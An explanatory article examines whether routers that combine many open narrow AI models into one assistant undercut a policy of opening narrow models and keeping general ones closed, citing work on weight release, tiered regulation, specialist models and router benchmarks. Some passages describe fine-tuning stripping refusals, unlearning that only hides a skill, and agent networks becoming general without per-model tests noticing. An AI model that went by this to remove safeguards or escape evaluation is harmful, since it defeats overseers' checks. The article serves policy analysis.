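# Routing systems that combine many open narrow AI models into general-purpose assistants

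## Open narrow models, closed general models, and the question of combining them

A routing system uses a controller, often a small model itself, to decide which of many AI models works on each request, while the user sees a single assistant. Companies build such systems mainly to save money, because a cheap model handles many requests as well as an expensive one does. Routing also affects one idea for limiting the dangers of AI, which is to let everyone have powerful models that do one kind of thing and keep the models that do nearly everything under their owners' control. If a controller can combine enough of the public models into something that works like a general assistant, that policy offers less protection than it appears to.

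### Weights and their release

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest models have billions or trillions of them. Training starts with weights that do the job badly and repeatedly adjusts them to improve a score on the training task. The resulting abilities are stored in the weights, not written down as rules, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

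An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers can use it only through the owner's service. People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

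*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats the irreversibility of open release as a defining feature of the problem. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. The owner of a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, withdraw a version or repair it for everybody at once. Once someone downloads an open model, the developer loses this control, and a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it. Licences that forbid certain uses are hard to enforce, and Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

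Recipients can also retrain the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can remove the refusals that a developer built in, sometimes by accident when the new data are harmless. The main remaining obstacle is that the largest open models take serious hardware and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models need less of both, and a specialist model can be small.

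According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after a model's release. A narrow model is protected in much the same way, because removing its guardrails does not unlock material it never learned. But a controller calls other models, and one that did learn the material can supply it.

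### Narrow and general

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay by a writer affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, makes the usual distinction between narrow and general models. A narrow model learns one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, and needs retraining for anything else. A general model handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones in use. General models are also harder to predict. A chess program may play moves that no human would foresee, but it will still be playing chess, whereas people can't be sure even what kind of thing a general model will do.

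Particular models can be hard to classify as narrow or general. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as narrow, and says image generators lack strong generality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 and several image generators as general-purpose systems. It includes the biology models because they are adaptable. A model that predicts protein structure also helps to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind. AlphaFold 3 covers more kinds of molecule than its predecessors, which explains some of the disagreement, but not the disagreement about image generators.

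Counting uses does not settle how general a system is either, because the same use can be described more or less broadly. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a social media platform that uses a language model to translate posts. The use could be called "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and each description gives a different breadth. The paper leans towards counting the tasks that outsiders can ask a system to do, so that a system offering many is general and one offering few is specialised, however complicated its insides. By that test, a chat window with two hundred narrow models behind it is a general system.

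### Aguirre's tiers

Breadth alone is not what worries Aguirre. The essay locates the danger where three properties meet. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight. Generality is wide scope plus the ability to learn new tasks. Intelligence is performance at the level of human experts on the tasks that the system does best. In Aguirre's scoring AlphaFold is intelligent but not general, GPT-4 is general but neither intelligent nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but not general. A system with all three at or above the level of top human experts is what the essay calls full artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building it until they can show that it is safe and controllable. The rules tighten as the properties accumulate:

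| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus a kill switch and other controls |
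| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same prohibition |

A superhuman protein predictor falls in RT-1 and needs no permission to train. The scheme thus leaves room for what Aguirre calls Tool AI. He is enthusiastic about it because it gives biologists and physicists powerful instruments without anyone building a system to replace biologists.

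The table covers training and deployment but not the publication of weights, so the rule "narrow models open, general models closed" (tiered release, for short) is other people's extension of Aguirre's logic. The extension makes sense because a narrow tool is still narrow without its guardrails, while a general model without them will help with nearly anything. But Aguirre is stricter than this rule. Keep The Future Human does not exempt open-weight models from safety criteria, and would probably put an expert virology model in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. Its chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, argues that people will likely remove any built-in safety measures from powerful systems released for modification, so governments will need strong restrictions on public release, comparable to those on details of nuclear technology.

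Earlier proposals sorted models by other measures. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes three of them: Solaiman's gradient of release from fully closed to fully open, Shevlane's "structured access" through interfaces that the developer controls, and the advice of Seger and co-authors against unrestricted release of the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. All of these proposals assess models individually, so none directly addresses what happens when someone connects several models that have each passed the assessment.

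### What Aguirre allows when tools are combined

Aguirre welcomes combining AI systems. The essay describes composite systems in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that humans can monitor. No component would come close to AGI. Only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would have to be "strictly controllable". This means that humans stay at the centre of the system and make the key decisions, and that wherever the system acts alone, its builders can state its probability of failure and justify that estimate.

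Those are conditions on whoever builds and runs the composite, and they make sense for a hospital or a licensed company. But anyone can get openly released components, including people who have not applied for a licence, and a narrow model's weights cannot enforce human oversight of a larger system that someone later builds around it.

A second provision would in principle cover composite systems. Aguirre would count the computation behind an AI output across every neural network that contributed to it, including training, so splitting one big model into many small ones would not hide the total. But the total can be tiny. By the essay's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and AlphaFold about a hundred-thousandth of that. A thousand AlphaFolds would take about 2 × 10²³, one-fiftieth of the level at which Aguirre would require reporting and one five-thousandth of the cap.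 The rule would constrain a pool more if developers made its specialists by fine-tuning a large general model, because the original model's training would count too.

### The prediction that breadth comes from combination

Aguirre cites the engineer Eric Drexler for the idea of composite systems, which Drexler had presented as a forecast. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is anything that performs a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a tile of that space, and broader services cover larger tiles. A gap between tiles represents a service that nobody has built yet.

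In Drexler's proposal, software can encode tasks and services as lists of numbers in the same space, with each task near the services suited to it, and then send the task to the nearest one. The search was already fast, since an algorithm from 2017 could find the hundred nearest entries among more than ten million within milliseconds on one processor. The hard part is finding an encoding that puts tasks near the services that can do them. When no existing service is close enough to a task, slower services would train a new one. Drexler concluded that such services, once integrated and extensible, constitute general artificial intelligence without a single agent in charge.

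Drexler thought generality in one system "a challenge, not a default" and expected diminishing returns from pursuing it. That forecast has held up poorly. Large language models have since combined translation, programming and medical question-answering in single networks, and developers now make many specialist models by tuning a general one. Tiered release depends on a separate question, whether enough well-joined services would amount to general ability. Drexler's argument on this question rests on the structure of knowledge. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day, and the knowledge needed to manage a chemical plant overlaps only slightly with what each department knows. If most work divides this way, little is lost by splitting it among models, but if much of it doesn't, the combined models would do worse on the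 tasks where a general model is most useful.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since revived the idea as a warning. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they argue that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but together can do what none can do alone. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial analysis report that no single agent in the group could produce. Agent A takes the request and delegates. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

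This thought experiment slightly favors the case for combining narrow models. B, C and D differ mostly in their tools (search, parsing, code execution), whereas models in a pool of open specialists would differ in what they know. A already has to understand the whole assignment. The paper's other premise, that single models are too uneven in their abilities to reach general capability first, rested partly on 2025 evidence that most models could not manage software tasks of more than three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

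The economic argument is stronger. A frontier model is an expensive way to do most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents, routers to assign work to them, and common protocols for communication between them. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network of these agents could become general suddenly, when a better orchestrator arrives, and that nobody might notice at first. They worry most about this happening unintentionally, because the developers of a deliberately modular system could at least build in safeguards. An assistant built from open models doesn't fit this distinction well, because someone builds it deliberately but nobody can make them add safeguards.

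*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about detection, using a mathematical model of agent populations. In the model, an operator can push a group into system-wide coordination by improving only the routing and communication, without changing any agent, so tests of the individual agents would miss it. In practice, however, AI teams face severe friction. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gathers evidence of this, including estimates that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer, and a remark by OpenAI researchers that agents in training tend to fall back on working separately. That evidence concerns copies of the same model. A pool of different specialists has more to gain from dividing the work, though it also has to communicate across fields.

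El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for specialised systems, partly for security and partly because engineers can state exactly what a specialised system should do. They object that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised models more heavily than general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on eyes than an ophthalmologist has. They also observe that any general capability is in principle a composition of specialised operations, since any computation breaks down into elementary steps. This is true, but those steps are carried out by enormous numbers of logic circuits on a chip, and it does not follow that fifty downloadable models are enough for general capability.

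They also report the best statistical argument against their own position, Stein's paradox. Estimating three or more quantities jointly, rather than separately, can always reduce the expected total squared error, even when the quantities are unrelated. Applied to AI, this favours one model trained on all the data over several that are each trained on part of it. They reply that the theorem ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, when some may be private or poisoned by an attacker.

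### The parts of an assembly

Several models and a controller that together act as one assistant make up an assembly. Drawn as a line, it looks like this:

**request → controller → workers from the pool → handoffs → answer**

The pool is the set of models that the controller can call, and a model that carries out a task is a worker. The simplest controller is a router, which picks one model for each query and returns its reply unchanged. A planning controller splits the task, writes instructions for the workers and uses their results. A handoff is the passing of partial results from one model to another, usually as text, so a router involves no handoffs. Some assemblies put the same question to several workers and have another model, the aggregator, write one answer based on theirs. In the financial report example, agent A is both planning controller and aggregator, B, C and D are workers,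 and the filings and revenue figures pass between them in handoffs.

To match a general model, an assembly of narrow models needs a good enough model for requests in any field, including those that fit no obvious category. In Drexler's terms, the models are tiles that must leave few gaps.

A routing system also needs a competent controller, because a pool of experts is little use if a question goes to the wrong one. Recognising what a request calls for may itself take a fair amount of general ability, in which case the system would still need a general model.

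Systems of narrow models still need to integrate knowledge across fields. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of isolated experts would already count as general intelligence, because human expertise is mostly domain-specific too. That may be a reasonable definition, but isolated experts are not enough for a user who asks whether a new compound is both safe to manufacture and patentable, because the answer to one half constrains the other. A general model works on both halves within one network. A system of narrow models has to send the relevant chemistry to the legal model in a message, and whatever the message omits is missing from the answer.

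## How narrow the available specialist models are

Published specialist models are seldom narrow. An open medical or legal model is usually a general language model with extra training in medicine or law, and it can still do most of what it could do before. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent systems in any one field are currently those that are fairly competent in every field, and that people who want a domain model typically tune a general one. This matters for tiered release because the best-known experiments on combining specialists use such models, and a rule that strictly required open models to be narrow would keep them closed.

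### General models with extra training

Developers have several ways to specialise a general model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes continued pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict the next word in a large body of text from the field, as in its original training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers when they pass a check. Many recent medical models go through more than one of these, but they all start from a model that can already handle language and has considerable general knowledge.

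One reason to build a specialist from an open general model is that the training takes little computing time. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, turned two such models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), into specialists in German law. They had a language model write questions and answers from the text of German statutes, filtered out the bad ones and kept 23,905 pairs. Training took nine to ten hours on a single graphics processor. Because training is this quick, people make many specialists. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Avengers*, counted 1,318 tuned versions of one small Llama model in May 2025, when the model was less than a year old.

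Starting from a good general model also gives better results. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two older legal specialists average 0.37 and 0.45 on a Chinese legal benchmark, while the general model Gemini 3 Pro Preview averages 0.75. The specialists probably score lower because their base models were weak and legal training didn't make up for it. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of legal models built on the general Qwen3, leaves existing legal models out of its comparison because they lag so far behind. Its smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, performs about as well as the general Qwen3 with 8 billion.

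*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra et al., 2026), a survey of 28 scientific disciplines, gives a different explanation for the success of small specialists. General models, it argues, use much of their capacity for casual conversation and many languages, while specialists use all of theirs for the vocabulary and notation of their field. This doesn't fit the survey's own examples very well, because the astronomy model AstroSage-70B and the finance model Fin-R1 are tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, which had already been trained on conversation and many languages. The argument better fits models that were never trained on such material.

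### Models that do one thing

AlphaFold takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a protein structure. A speech transcriber takes sound and returns text, and an image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Users can't ask any of these models to draft a contract, because none of them takes instructions as input. Some narrow models are the best existing tools for their task. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of GraphCast, a weather model that overtook traditional numerical forecasting.

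Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including protein structures, images, tables and time series, and found no evidence that language models have generally replaced specialist models. Specialist models often have useful assumptions built into their design. An image network, for example, can treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture, while a language model has to learn such regularities from text and often doesn't. In one experiment Rezaee cites, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained matched or beat the originals. Language models did compete well when there were very few examples to learn from. Rezaee screened the papers alone, which leaves some room for selection effects, but the pattern recurs across fields that have little contact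 with one another.

A policy of releasing narrow models openly makes most sense for models like protein predictors, but these are hard to combine into an assistant. A tuned medical model accepts a question in plain English, whereas a protein predictor needs input in exactly the right form. The controller has to do all the general work, including preparing that input and working out what the output means for the user.

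### When narrow data are not enough

Developers could in principle train a language model on one field from the start. Michaud and colleagues built a toy problem to find out when this fails. A network sees a string of 68 zeros and ones. The first four are switches, and each switch has its own four positions among the other 64. If only one switch is on, the answer is the parity of its four positions, meaning whether they hold an odd or even number of ones. If all four switches are on, the answer is the parity of all sixteen positions. The network has to learn which positions matter from examples with correct answers.

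The sixteen-position task is extremely hard to learn directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions out of 64, and a network that has found fifteen of the right ones still does no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy gives no sign that it is close. Each four-position task has only 635,376 possibilities.

The researchers trained 40 small networks, each from a different random start, on the sixteen-position task alone. After two billion examples, none had learned it. When the researchers mixed in equal numbers of examples from the four easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the sixteen-position task, typically within 200 million examples. With one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 networks learned it, and they took longer. A plausible explanation is that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them, which is another four-position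 problem.

A network may need broad data to learn a narrow skill if that skill depends on easier ones that never appear separately in the narrow data. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad corpus of text. But legal and medical reasoning look more like their task than driving does. A model that doesn't already understand ordinary sentences, simple arithmetic and roughly how businesses work will have trouble learning much from a commercial code.

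### Cutting a general model down

Another way to make a specialist model is to train a general model and keep only the abilities the specialist needs. Pruning deletes parts of the network, usually those that matter least to the target task. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the general model's outputs on that task.

Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning on toy networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, deleting neurons to keep one family and remove the other. Performance on the wanted family fell quickly, although 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. That training could often restore part of the unwanted family too, because the two were entangled in the same neurons. The degree of entanglement depended on the network's random starting point. When the researchers trained the network with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards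 zero before pruning it, the network kept the wanted skills, and they could not recover the others at any level of pruning.

On more realistic tasks, pruning was an efficient way to make small models. Pruned networks needed fewer neurons and less data than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. A Llama model with about a billion weights, pruned and then briefly retrained, also predicted Python code better than new networks trained on code or trained to imitate a larger Llama.

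The digit and Python models were not tested on anything else, so it remains unknown how many unwanted skills survived. One result suggests that pruning alone is a poor way to remove them. After the retraining, deleting parts at random worked as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, so the method had not found separate "Python neurons" to keep.

### Measuring narrowness

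A specialist model's score inside its field is weak evidence of how narrow the model is. A regulator would also need to know its score outside the field and how much further training it would take to restore missing skills.

The outside score needs a correction for guessing. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, has four options per question, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If *c* is the score from guessing, *B* the base model's score and *S* the specialist's, then the share of outside ability that survives tuning is

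(*S* − *c*) / (*B* − *c*)

A share of 1 means that tuning removed nothing, and 0 means that the tuned model does no better than guessing. MedGemma's scores outside medicine come from Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), and its medical scores come from *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. The results for three tuned models are below.

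| Specialist | Inside the field, before → after | Outside, before → after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, German law (Bashir and colleagues) | 36.8 → 76.4, open questions on the civil code | 71.6 → 71.0, MMLU | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German law (Bashir and colleagues) | 39.2 → 59.2, same questions | 68.1 → 67.1, MMLU | 98% |
| MedGemma 27B, medicine | 0.461 → 0.502, average win rate against other models | 67.5 → 60.2, MMLU Pro | 87% |

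None of these models is narrow in any useful sense. MedGemma lost the most general ability, but its score on a multilingual general test fell only from 75.1 to 74.5. The KALAVAI project, which trains experts separately and then joins them, also measured what its experts lose outside their fields. Bashir and colleagues trained the German-law models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so deleting the added weights restores the general model.

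Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, created a real gap in language models' abilities by training them on educational web text from which a classifier had removed medical words and phrases. The models, which had up to 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their scores on science, technology and the humanities barely changed. Performance in biology, which borders on medicine, fell slightly. On medical text, the largest model did only as well as one trained on the unfiltered data with a 7,000th of the computation.

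Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered one. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary model that had undergone unlearning, a technique that scrambles a trained model's internal handling of a subject. The unlearned model needed 13 times less text to catch up than the filtered one, so unlearning had mostly hidden the skill. However, they removed one subject and kept the rest. A medical model fit for a strict tier would need the reverse, and medical text is full of chemistry, statistics and ordinary English.

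### Specialists against newer general models

The breadth of tuned specialists might be acceptable if they were much better than general models at their own subjects, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models and found that medical tuning usually improves on the base model, but the advantage doesn't last long. On questions with checkable answers, the medical model Baichuan-M2 scored 0.552, compared with 0.500 for the older Qwen model it came from. A newer general Qwen model of similar size scored 0.559, although Baichuan-M2 still did better on open-ended questions. General models from Google and OpenAI took first place in both categories.

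Some specialist models do not outperform the general models they are built on. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on photographs of wounds they had not seen before. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, both ahead of the medical models, and neither version of MedGemma beat Gemma 3, the general model it is built on. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, did worse at interpreting medical jargon than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it.

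The best recent case for specialists is KMed-31B, which a team at the Korean company Naver tuned from Google's Gemma 4. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), it scored 51.5 on HealthBench Hard, a test of difficult health conversations, up from 23.8 for its base model, and beat every other model in the comparison, including closed ones. The gain is large, but the scores aren't adjusted for length, and longer answers have more chances to satisfy a grading checklist. Because training for one kind of medical task tends to damage another, the team trained a separate specialist for each kind, then distilled them into one model instead of using a router.

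Law follows a similar pattern. Bashir and colleagues' tuned Gemma scored 76.4% on questions about the German civil code, ahead of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning at 74.7%, but on messier legal documents from the web it lost by 54.5% to 77.2%. Specialists do better where general models have seen little of the material. *SteuerLLM* (2026) describes a German tax-law model that outscored a general model more than twice its size on real exams, where most open general models got under 25%. *Small but mighty* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on a *Financial Times* report, describes a legal version of Kimi 2.6 that matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. This specialist is a version of one of the larger general models available for download, with a trillion weights.

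*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that three of five code models did slightly better than their general counterparts, while the general DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on every task. Developers keep releasing open coding models, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists recent ones from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

Specialists therefore depend heavily on how recent and capable their general base model is. A tier that kept general models closed would leave open specialists without new bases, and they would fall further behind unless companies tuned closed models and released the resulting models. But those would also be general models.

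### What the experimental pools contain

Zhang and colleagues' Avengers, one of the best-known systems that combine open models, uses ten models of about 7 billion weights each, which software picked from 22 candidates. Some are tuned for a field, and others are general models that differ because different developers trained them. All are language models that will attempt any question. The router sent about 40% of the questions from a medical exam to UltraMedical, a medical model, and about half of the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, to Fin-R1, a finance model. If Fin-R1 is often the best choice for school science, it is a general model despite its finance tuning.

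Other pools look similar. LLMRouterBench, a benchmark for routers, has a pool of 20 models that mixes small general models with tuned ones. The specialist tools in ToolOrchestra include language models tuned for mathematics and code.

| Kind of model | Examples in the experiments | Open under a strict tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned general model | Fin-R1 and UltraMedical in the Avengers | No, because most outside ability survives |
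| Small general model | Much of the Avengers pool | No, unless the rule exempts small models |
| Single-task model | None in the Avengers | Yes |

These experiments are therefore a fair test of a lax tier, in which a developer's label is enough to make a model narrow, but a weak test of a strict one. Their workers can follow instructions, ask for a particular format and cover for one another, and a strict pool would lack most of these abilities. Even a modest step towards specialisation can lower performance. *MapCoder-Lite* (2025) describes a programming system in which small models act as planner, coder and debugger. The system solved 28.3% of a set of programming problems with a general Qwen model in every role, but only 18.9% with Qwen's coding model in every role. Using the coding model only as the coder also lowered the score.

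A strict pool would also have gaps in its coverage. Ferdinan and colleagues found no dedicated reasoning models for sociology and education, for archaeology and history, or for the study of cultures and the arts. A tuned general model can still answer questions on these subjects using what its base model learned, but a pool of protein predictors and transcribers would have to leave them to the controller. A strict pool would, however, include tools that are far better at their own tasks than any 7-billion-weight language model, and the Avengers pool has no such tools. The experiments probably overstate how well a strict pool would handle everyday questions, and they are a poor guide to what it could do in structural biology.

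## Sending each query to one model

A router passes on one model's reply unchanged, so it can beat the best single model in its pool only if the models fail on different questions and it can predict which of them will succeed. Routers are good at distinguishing a maths question from a legal one, but much worse at predicting which of several similar models will solve a particular maths problem.

### How a router chooses

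Routers vary a great deal in construction, but Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, fit them all into one scheme. The router first encodes the query. Usually it computes an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a language model produces from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some routers use a label such as "maths" or "contract law" instead. The router then estimates each model's chance of answering correctly, generally from the models' records on similar queries. Finally it takes cost into account and sends the query to the model with the highest value of

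*q* − *λc*

Here *q* is the estimated chance of success in percentage points, *c* is the price in dollars per thousand queries, and *λ* is the number of points the operator will give up to save a dollar of that price. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of success and costs $20, while another has an 85% chance and costs $2. If *λ* is zero, the router picks the expensive model. If *λ* is half a point per dollar, the expensive model's value drops to 80 and the cheap one's to 84, so the router picks the cheap one.

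### When routing beats the best single model

Take three models whose scores differ by field:

| Model | Maths | Code | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| C (general) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

C is the best single model overall, but A and B each beat it by 20 points in their own field. A router that always recognises the field sends maths to A, code to B and law to C, and averages 73.3.

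A real router makes mistakes. If a misrouted query is equally likely to go to either of the wrong models, misrouted queries score 50 in maths, 45 in code and 35 in law, or 43.3 on average. A router that is right with probability *p* therefore scores

73.3*p* + 43.3(1 − *p*) = 43.3 + 30*p*

A router has to pick the right model about 56% of the time to match model C. Picking at random is right a third of the time and scores 53.3, so a router can be well above chance and still do worse than sending every query to C.

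Tiered release would take C out of the pool. Even perfect routing would then score only 66.7, because the best remaining score in law is A's 40. Routing mistakes would also lower the score more, since every misrouted query would go to the other specialist. The score would be 33.3 + 33.3*p*, so the router would have to be right 80% of the time to match the general model, which the router's users cannot download.

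All of this assumes the router picks a model for each field. An oracle that picks a model for each question would score about 91% if the three models' mistakes were independent, since at least one of them would be right that often. A router can get from 60% to 73.3% by recognising the subject, but to get closer to 91% it has to predict which models will answer each question correctly.

### The Avengers recipe

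The Avengers, a system of ten small open models by Zhang and colleagues, shows that a router can be simple. The researchers took questions with known answers from 15 public benchmarks in maths, code, logic, general knowledge and recognising emotions in dialogue, and set aside 70% of them for preparation. An existing embedding model turned each question into 3,584 numbers, and k-means, a standard algorithm, grouped similar questions into 64 clusters. Each of the ten models then answered the preparation questions and received a score for each cluster.

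When a new question arrives, the system embeds it, finds the nearest cluster and looks up which model scored highest on that cluster. That model answers the question ten times, and the system returns the most common answer.

The software chose the pool by giving each of the 22 candidates one point for every cluster in which it ranked first, half a point for second place, a third for third place and so on, then keeping the ten with the highest totals. This favours specialists, so a model that comes first in a quarter of the clusters and near the bottom elsewhere beats one that comes fourth everywhere.

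| System | Average over 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 |
| Best single small model | 60.9 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 68.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 |
| Best small model for each benchmark | 69.6 |
| Avengers | 70.5 |
| Oracle | 83.7 |

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Avengers beat GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's flagship, on nine of the 15 benchmarks, including a set of competition maths problems (61.7 to 45.0). The Avengers lost on graduate-level science (55.8 to 62.1), and their largest loss was on medical exam questions (73.9 to 88.8), even though their pool included a medical model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these losses to GPT-4.1's greater size and broader knowledge, which a router can't supply if no model in its pool has them.

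Voting accounts for much of the Avengers' overall result. When the chosen model answered only once, the system's average on the non-coding tasks fell from 67.0 to 59.2, a much bigger drop than its 1.3-point lead over GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues describe giving ten tries to the small models and the rival routers, but not to the GPT models. Routing also helps apart from voting, since the best single small model had ten tries too and scored 9.6 points less than the Avengers.

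Most of that gain comes from recognising the type of question. Choosing the best small model for each benchmark already scores 69.6, and the 64 clusters add less than a point. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the preparation questions, which made the types easy to recognise. The method still beat the best single model on average across five other benchmarks, scoring 74.4 against 68.0.

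An operator can add a newly released model without retraining by running it on the preparation questions and recording its scores. A pool of three models was enough to match GPT-4.1, and the gains from adding more levelled off at about ten. Extra models helped little in maths and logic, because one model dominated those subjects.

### Other ways to predict success

A nearest-neighbour router finds the past queries most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them, without using clusters.

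A learned classifier replaces the lookup with a network trained on the models' records on past queries. For each new query, it estimates every model's probability of success. In principle it can learn patterns that similarity misses, such as a model that handles algebra well until the numbers get large. The operator usually has to retrain it whenever the pool changes.

Other routers learn from preferences. RouteLLM trains on people's choices between two models' answers, such as the votes on the website Chatbot Arena. It estimates how likely a strong model's answer is to be preferred to a weak model's, and calls the strong model only when that probability passes a threshold. Preferences suit requests with no single correct answer, and they can vary from person to person. Feng and colleagues collected 234 comparisons from 15 people using a chat service. A router that took account of who was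 asking agreed with 83% of the choices in conversations it had not trained on, though there were only eight such conversations.

A cascade decides whether to try another model based on the first one's answer. In FrugalGPT, a cheap model replies first and a scoring model rates the reply. If the score is too low, the query goes to a stronger model. The scorer can use the reply as well as the question, but hard queries need two calls, and if the scorer accepts a wrong answer, the query never reaches the stronger model.

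*ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) gets some of that extra information without a full reply. A small "scout" model reads the query, and simple classifiers use the scout's internal activity to predict which of five open models would answer correctly. Two of the five are tuned for maths and code. The router chose a model that answered correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for random choice and 82.7% for the oracle. The comparison leaves out the best single model, so it doesn't show whether routing was better than sending every query to that model.

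### The same test for ten routers

For years, most teams tested each new router on their own pool of models and questions. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares ten routing methods on the same tests, using two pools of models. One has 20 open models with about 7 billion weights each, tested on questions from 15 datasets. The other has 13 flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on ten harder datasets.

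The benchmark has two main measures. Gain is the percentage by which the router's accuracy exceeds that of a baseline, such as the best single model, calculated on each dataset and then averaged. In the three-model example, perfect routing by field gains a third in maths, a third in code and nothing in law, or 22% on average. The gap to the oracle is the percentage by which the router's accuracy falls short of the oracle's, averaged in the same way. Because both measures use ratios, a rise in accuracy from 10% to 20% on a hard dataset counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80% on an easier one.

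On the small models, the plain average accuracies were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 |
| RouterDC | 61.3 |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.0 |
| GraphRouter | 70.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9 |
| Avengers | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

The top four routers scored within 1.7 points of one another despite very different designs. MODEL-SAT, for example, has about 14 billion trainable weights, while the Avengers has none. RouterDC, a trained router, scored nearly seven points lower than sending every query to Qwen3-8B. The Avengers closed only about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, and no router beat using the best model for each dataset. Some of the people who built the Avengers also built the benchmark, but this hardly matters because the top methods scored so close together.

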